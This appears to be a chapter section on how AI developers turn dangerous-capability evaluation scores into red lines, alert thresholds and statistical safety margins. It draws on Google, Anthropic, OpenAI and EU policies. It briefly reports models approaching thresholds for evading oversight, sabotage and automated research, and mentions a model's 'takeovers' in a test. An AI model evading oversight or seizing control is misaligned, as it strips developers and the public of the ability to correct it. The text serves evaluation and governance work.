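Testing human experts can show whether the tasks are reasonable. If people who could carry out a real attack often fail the test, it is probably too strict or measures the wrong skills. For example, if ten qualified hackers attempt a practice network and three fail, a pass/fail test has an observed hit rate of 70% for humans. If people without the relevant skills often pass, the test will raise false alarms.

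Experts and models also fail for different reasons. Unlike a model, a person won't lose track of a plan because the record of earlier steps has grown too long, and is less likely to have memorized the solution from a public website. Evaluators can therefore learn little from expert results about whether they gave a model the right prompt, tools or budget, which is what hidden-ability models are best at testing.

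## How scores become red lines

Nobody knows how often an evaluation misses a dangerous model, but developers still have to decide which results require them to act. AI companies began to publish policies for making this decision in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies rely on capability thresholds. A threshold is a red line if crossing it commits the developer to stronger safeguards or a halt.

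Red lines are usually descriptions rather than scores. Google's red line for cyberattacks, for example, is a model that helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". No test measures expected harm directly, so Google also needs a measurable warning threshold and people to judge how close a model is to the red line.

### Google's alert thresholds

When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its first safety framework, it planned to test models often enough to be warned before any reached a dangerous level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of that policy, keeps this plan. Its red lines, called "critical capability levels", each describe the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm in one of the main ways Google foresees. Below each critical level, Google sets an alert threshold to flag any model that might reach that level before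 the next full assessment. Google doesn't fix the size of the gap between the two, called the safety buffer, but it may test more often or adjust the alert threshold if faster progress makes the buffer too small.

After an alert, Google works out how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means stronger safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may change the alert threshold instead.

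Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February, reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, notes that safeguards remained active. An earlier Gemini model also reached the cyber alert threshold, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Google used eight challenges to judge how much that model could help attackers, covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and operational security. Each challenge solved adds 12.5 percentage points to the score. A score this coarse may be good enough for a warning that experts then investigate, but it would be a poor basis for the red line itself.

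Two alerts without a crossing may mean that the buffer works as intended. But if every new model sets off the alert, it no longer distinguishes between models, and Google would have a good reason to raise the threshold. Outsiders would struggle to tell this from raising the threshold to avoid inconvenient alerts. Google could help them tell the difference by publishing the old and new thresholds with the same models' scores against both.

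Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", which cover less severe harm.

| Line | What it marks | What Google does |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | The model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment | Investigates and plans a response |
| Tracked capability level | The model could contribute to significant but not severe harm | Assesses the remaining risk and applies proportionate safeguards |
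| Critical capability level | Without safeguards, the model could contribute to severe harm | Also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |

Tracked levels exist for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for a model's ability to evade human oversight, but not yet for cyberattacks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows this division and assesses weapons and loss of control separately at each of the two levels. More levels allow a more gradual response, but each one adds a boundary that people can dispute. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, objects that Google doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

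### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

Anthropic started with a more mechanical system. Its 2023 policy required new tests whenever a model's *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, had grown fourfold. The tests also had to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed would need at least six times its effective compute to become dangerous. At the next test, after fourfold growth, it would still need another 1.5-fold increase.

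The buffer was hard to put into practice. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied on rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal as long as ability rose fairly smoothly with scale. Ability may not keep rising smoothly, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned models.

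Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, along with its preset tests. According to the record of past changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), preset tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold, and the company's most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. From then on, Anthropic had to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

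Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, went further. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it said, some models clearly approached a threshold without clearly passing it. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its main example is biology, where models pass the quick tests but the slow laboratory trials have not settled how dangerous they are. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made it harder to convince others.

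The company now separates the measures it plans to take by itself from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry. It also says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Crossing a threshold still has consequences. For example, if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the company's risk report leaves out important information, an outside reviewer has to examine the full version.

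In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already partly avoided the problem by promising a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It is much easier to tell whether a new model is clearly better than an old one than whether it can automate research.

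In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the current threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing that bases this decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day before the filing, Anthropic had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier statement concerns a single model, while the decision concerns where the company's research is heading.

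### OpenAI's two levels and the EU's Code

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets an "indicator threshold" for each in advance. When a model's score passes a threshold, OpenAI can follow up with slower "deep dives", such as trials with human experts. As at Google, a high enough score leads to a closer look, but people decide whether the model has crossed the red line.

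OpenAI responded in August when it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", and Anthropic adopted safeguards for models without knowing whether they had passed a threshold. Acting under this uncertainty puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a model is safe.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) formalizes some of these habits. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each serious risk, signatories normally define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They then add a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the evaluators failed to draw out its full ability, or the safeguards work less well than expected. They also have to elicit the model's abilities as well as realistic attackers could, and estimate when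 they will have a model that passes the next tier.

The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. For tests that produce a success rate, developers can calculate much of it.

### A margin for sampling error

Suppose a developer draws a red line at a 10% success rate on a dangerous task, and its model succeeds in 6 of 100 runs. The score is below the line, but the true success rate may not be. To find out how high it could plausibly be, evaluators calculate the rate *u* at which they would see six or fewer successes only 5% of the time:

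(1 − *u*)¹⁰⁰ + 100*u*(1 − *u*)⁹⁹ + … + C(100, 6)*u*⁶(1 − *u*)⁹⁴ = 0.05

The terms are the probabilities of each number of successes from zero to six. The solution is 11.5%, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate. That bound is above the red line, so the evaluators can't rule out that the model has crossed it.

With 100 runs, the model could succeed at most four times and stay below the red line, because four successes give an upper bound of 8.9% and five give 10.2%. More runs lower the bound if the success rate stays the same. At a 6% success rate, the bound is 9.5% after 200 runs and 7.4% after 1,000.

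The table compares two rules for 100 runs. Under the first, evaluators clear any model that scores below 10%. Under the second, they clear a model only if the upper bound is below 10%.

| True success rate | Chance of clearance by score | Chance of clearance by upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99.9% | 82% |
| 6% | 92% | 28% |
| 10% | 45% | 2% |
| 12% | 23% | 0.5% |

If evaluators judged by the score alone, they would clear a model exactly on the red line almost half the time. Using the upper bound nearly eliminates that mistake, but it also holds back most models with a true rate of 6%. With 1,000 attempts, evaluators would avoid almost all of these false alarms. The 95% confidence level is a convention. A developer that considers a miss far worse than a false alarm could choose a higher level, for the same reason that it would choose a lower cost-based cut-off.

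The rules also create different incentives. If only the score counts, a developer benefits from testing less. A model with a true success rate of 12% has a 28% chance of failing all ten runs and scoring 0%. If the upper bound counts, ten runs cannot clear a model, because the bound is 26% even when all of them fail. The developer needs at least 29 straight failures, and has a reason to pay for more runs if its model sometimes succeeds.

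Developers could still abuse the upper bound by repeating the test until the model passes. A model exactly on the red line has a 2.4% chance of passing one batch of 100 runs, but a 21% chance of passing at least one of ten batches. The rule should therefore set the number of runs in advance and require that all of them be counted.

### A margin for progress before the next test

The upper bound describes the model on the day of the test. Before the next test, someone may build better tools for the model, or the developer may train it further. The margin has to cover this progress as well as the time needed to install new safeguards.

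One way to calculate it uses the odds of success. If the odds could grow by a factor *m* before the developer is ready to respond, then

odds at the alert threshold = odds at the red line / *m*

A 10% red line corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. If the odds could triple in the meantime, the alert threshold is at odds of 1 to 27, or 3.6%. The upper bound on the model's success rate has to stay below that threshold, so more than 25 successes in 1,000 runs, a measured score of just over 2.5%, would set off the alert. With only 100 runs, a single success would do so.

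Evaluators need a further margin when elicitation is weak. If a determined attacker could double the model's odds of success with a better set-up, the alert threshold drops to odds of 1 to 54, or 1.8%. The evaluators would then need 164 straight failures to clear the model, so even 100 would be too few.

The same approach works for time horizons. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, the tests are *T* months apart and new safeguards take *R* months to install, then

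alert threshold = red line / 2^((*T* + *R*)/*D*)

With a red line of 40 hours, a doubling time of four months and tests every six months, an alert threshold of about 14 hours would be low enough if safeguards were ready immediately. If safeguards took three months to prepare, the threshold would have to be about eight hours. Testing every three months would then bring it back up to about 14 hours, so a developer that tests more often can leave a smaller margin below the red line.

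The hard part is estimating how fast ability will grow. Suppose that over the last four intervals between tests, the odds of success doubled three times and grew eightfold once. A margin based on the typical increase would have been too small for the eightfold one, so it is safer to use the largest past increase. Even that can be too small if a new model improves more than any before it.

On pass/fail tests of long tasks, there may be no margin large enough. On Zero Energy, for example, evaluators couldn't have set an alert threshold below GPT-5.6 Sol's score, because that score was zero. They would have needed a different test to anticipate GPT-6 Astra's takeovers.

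### Easier tests as yellow lines

A yellow-line test is an easier test that a model should pass well before it reaches the red line. For a network attack, it could cover one difficult step, or the same attack with several hints. If the model fails the easier test, the developer can postpone the full one, which may be much more expensive. Similarly, when Google updates a model, it may run lighter versions of its early warning tests to confirm that the new version is still below its critical and tracked levels.

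An ability scale can help evaluators choose the cut-off. Suppose the dangerous task has a difficulty of 4 and the easier one a difficulty of 2, with a slope of 1 for both. A model that succeeds at the dangerous task 10% of the time should succeed at the easier one 45% of the time. Evaluators should therefore set the yellow line far enough below 45% to allow for sampling error and progress. The easier test also needs fewer runs, since its success rate is closer to 50%.

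The calculation depends on how the two tasks compare in difficulty. If the dangerous task has a difficulty of 3.5 instead of 4, a model that succeeds at the easier task only 33% of the time already reaches 10% on the dangerous one. Evaluators who are unsure which difficulty is right should start from 33%. The less they know about how the tasks compare, the lower they have to set the yellow line, and the more false alarms it will cause.

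Some models may also fail the easier test for a reason that wouldn't stop them on the full test, such as an unfamiliar tool. Using several different yellow-line tests reduces this risk. The developer also needs the full test ready when the alert comes. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and a developer that starts such work only after an alert may use up its whole margin.

### Why rules use binary triggers

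A rule with a single cut-off is easy to check. If a developer has promised to add safeguards once a model succeeds in five of 100 runs, an outsider needs only the logs to see whether the model has reached that threshold. Other precise commitments are also easy to check. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The delay made little difference to safety, but the company could not have identified it so clearly if it had only promised to test "regularly".

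Regulators also need a definite point at which a duty begins. A company can more easily challenge a fine under a law that only requires more caution as models become more capable than under one that names a test, a cut-off and a required response.

Choosing a cut-off before a model exists can also protect a company from its own later judgment. At that stage, the company doesn't know exactly how the model will score, so it has less reason to argue for a particular line. Afterwards, it may have spent a great deal of money on the model and may have competitors close behind.

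However, experts can disagree about whether a model meets a yes/no condition such as "significantly helps people with basic training make a biological weapon." Anthropic's zone of ambiguity came from conditions of this kind. Replacing the description with a score makes the rule easier to apply, but the score may be a poor measure of the danger, and the clearest triggers are often the least directly related to the harm.

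A single cut-off also means that a model just below the line needs no new safeguards, although it is nearly as dangerous as one just above. A developer whose model scores slightly above the line could therefore gain a lot by lowering its score with fewer tokens or a weaker prompt. Several tiers, like Google's, make each step smaller, so developers gain less by staying under any one line.

### What continuous scores add, and how they can mislead

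A continuous score can show how far a model is from the red line and how fast successive models are approaching it. Developers need this information to set a buffer, and companies that sign the EU's Code need it to estimate when they will reach the next tier. A continuous score also lets developers strengthen their response as the danger grows. For example, a developer could limit access to a model's hacking functions at one level and require identity checks at a higher one.

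The main weakness of a progress score is that it doesn't determine when to act. Suppose a model's score on a simulated attack rises from 52% to 58%. One expert may see a clear warning, while another points out that the extra steps were harmless scouting. Without an agreed cut-off, people who want to release the model can accept the score and still deny that any action is needed.

Small changes can also look more meaningful than they are. A report might give one model a score of 6% and the next 8%, each from 100 runs, but two extra successes could easily be luck. An index that combines many tests may have several decimal places and still depend on debatable weights.

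If a developer compares each model only with the one before it, small increases in danger can add up to a large one. Suppose the developer releases a new model whenever it looks only slightly more dangerous than its predecessor, and each release multiplies the odds of a successful attack by 1.5. If the first model, which the developer judged safe, succeeds 2% of the time, six releases later the rate is 19%, even though no single step looked alarming. A fixed red line prevents this drift as long as the developer doesn't move it.

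Companies change their red lines. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and its threshold for automated research in April and July. The April change clarified that the rate of AI progress had to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity wasn't enough. Under the July change, the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Both changes ruled out broader readings that might have required Anthropic to declare the threshold crossed sooner.

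The company declared a crossing in November, so it did not use the narrower definition to avoid one altogether. It also publishes each revision with the changes marked, and explained that it wanted to capture the start of AI rapidly improving itself. But advance commitments are supposed to prevent companies from revising a threshold as models approach it. Even when the company gives a reasonable explanation, outsiders still have to judge whether each change corrected a mistake or made the rule more convenient.

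### Continuous measurement with a fixed cut-off

Developers can measure ability on a continuous scale, publish the result for every model, and still act at a cut-off they chose beforehand.

The table continues the earlier example, with a red line at 10% and enough margin for the odds of success to triple before the developer is ready. The alert therefore triggers at more than 25 successes in 1,000 runs. The figures are for four invented models.

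| Model | Successes in 1,000 runs | Upper bound | Score against the red line | Verdict with margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.9% | under | clear |
| 2 | 11 | 1.8% | under | clear |
| 3 | 32 | 4.3% | under | alert |
| 4 | 90 | 10.6% | under | red line not ruled out |

An evaluator who only compared scores with the red line would report the same result for all four models. One who also used margins would raise an alert at the third model, one generation before evaluators can no longer rule out a crossing. The continuous scores are useful even earlier, when only the first two models have been tested and both are clear. The odds of success nearly tripled from the first model to the second, so a forecaster could have predicted that two more steps of this size would bring the success rate to about 8%.

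The cut-off binds a developer only if the developer also states in advance which tasks it will use, how many runs and tokens it will allow, how it will calculate the upper bound, and what it will do after an alert. Otherwise it could keep the 10% line and make the test harder for the model. Elicitation standards matter as much as statistics, because a developer that elicits poorly can keep any score low.

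Anthropic's reason for giving up preset tests is a serious problem for this approach. If the best tests change every few months, a rule that names particular tasks will soon be out of date. A developer could instead commit to a procedure for replacing them. Before retiring a test, it would run the old and new tests on the same models and set the new cut-off at the equivalent level. If the new test were less sensitive, the developer would have to lower the cut-off. It would apply the change only to models it had not yet tested.

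The developer should also be able to add safeguards on its own, but not remove them. If experts see danger that the tests missed, they could declare that a model has crossed the line despite a low score. If the score is over the line but they believe the model is safe, the safeguards would stay until an independent reviewer agreed. Google's ability to change an alert threshold after an alert would fit this arrangement if someone outside the company had to approve the change.

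Even with this combination, a laboratory trial may be inconclusive, and no one may know which success rate on a biology test corresponds to a serious risk of an attack. But the developer can agree in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. If it has promised to add safeguards unless the upper bound is below the line, it must add them when the result is ambiguous.

### Limits on the speed of progress

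Some proposed rules concern how fast ability grows rather than how high it is. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress that would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would need a continuous measure, because a growth rate can't be calculated from pass/fail verdicts such as "under, under, over".

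Developers' policies already contain thresholds based on speed. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers two cases. In one, models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the other, Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would have without major contributions from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained pace before those contributions. Automation must also be a plausible cause of the faster progress.

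Anthropic illustrates the doubling with effective compute. If it normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled rate means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9). OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a higher bar for part of its "Critical" level, requiring a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google's first critical level for AI research requires that AI has already helped make progress substantially faster than historical rates. In October, its Gemini 4 Argon report found no significant acceleration of the whole research process, although AI had automated some parts.

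These thresholds differ in how early they give warning. Under Google's wording, the acceleration must already have happened, so there is little notice. Anthropic can act on what it expects, as it did in its November decision, but outsiders can't check an expectation as easily as an observed result.

The choice of scale can determine whether progress seems to be speeding up. Suppose three successive models succeed at a task 2%, 12% and 45% of the time. In percentage points, the second improvement is more than three times the first (33 points compared with 10). In the logarithm of the odds, the unit many ability scales use, it is slightly smaller (1.8 compared with 1.9). A regulator that limited growth in percentage points might block the third model, while one that used the other scale would see no acceleration. Lawmakers would have to choose the scale themselves or leave an important political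 decision to the evaluators.

The speed of progress is also harder to measure than ability. In an earlier example, 50 attempts were enough to estimate a model's ability to within about 0.7 units. The difference between two such estimates is uncertain by about 1.0, because both contain errors. To tell whether progress has sped up, evaluators have to compare two differences, which takes three models and raises the uncertainty to about 1.7. If models normally improve by one unit per generation, evaluators could not reliably detect a doubling of that rate. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.17 would take 100 times as many attempts.

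Better elicitation would also complicate a limit on increases in ability. Suppose last year's model had an ability of 2.0 with the tools available then and reaches 2.6 with this year's tools, while a new model reaches 3.5 with the same new tools. Ability has risen by 1.5 units since last year, but only 0.9 of that comes from the new model. A limit meant to give society time to adapt should count all 1.5, since attackers can use better tools too. A limit on how large a step developers may take in training should count only the 0.9, which requires retesting the old model with the new tools. Under either limit, a developer would benefit from eliciting less from its newest model, so the regulator would have to fix the level of effort or run the tests itself.
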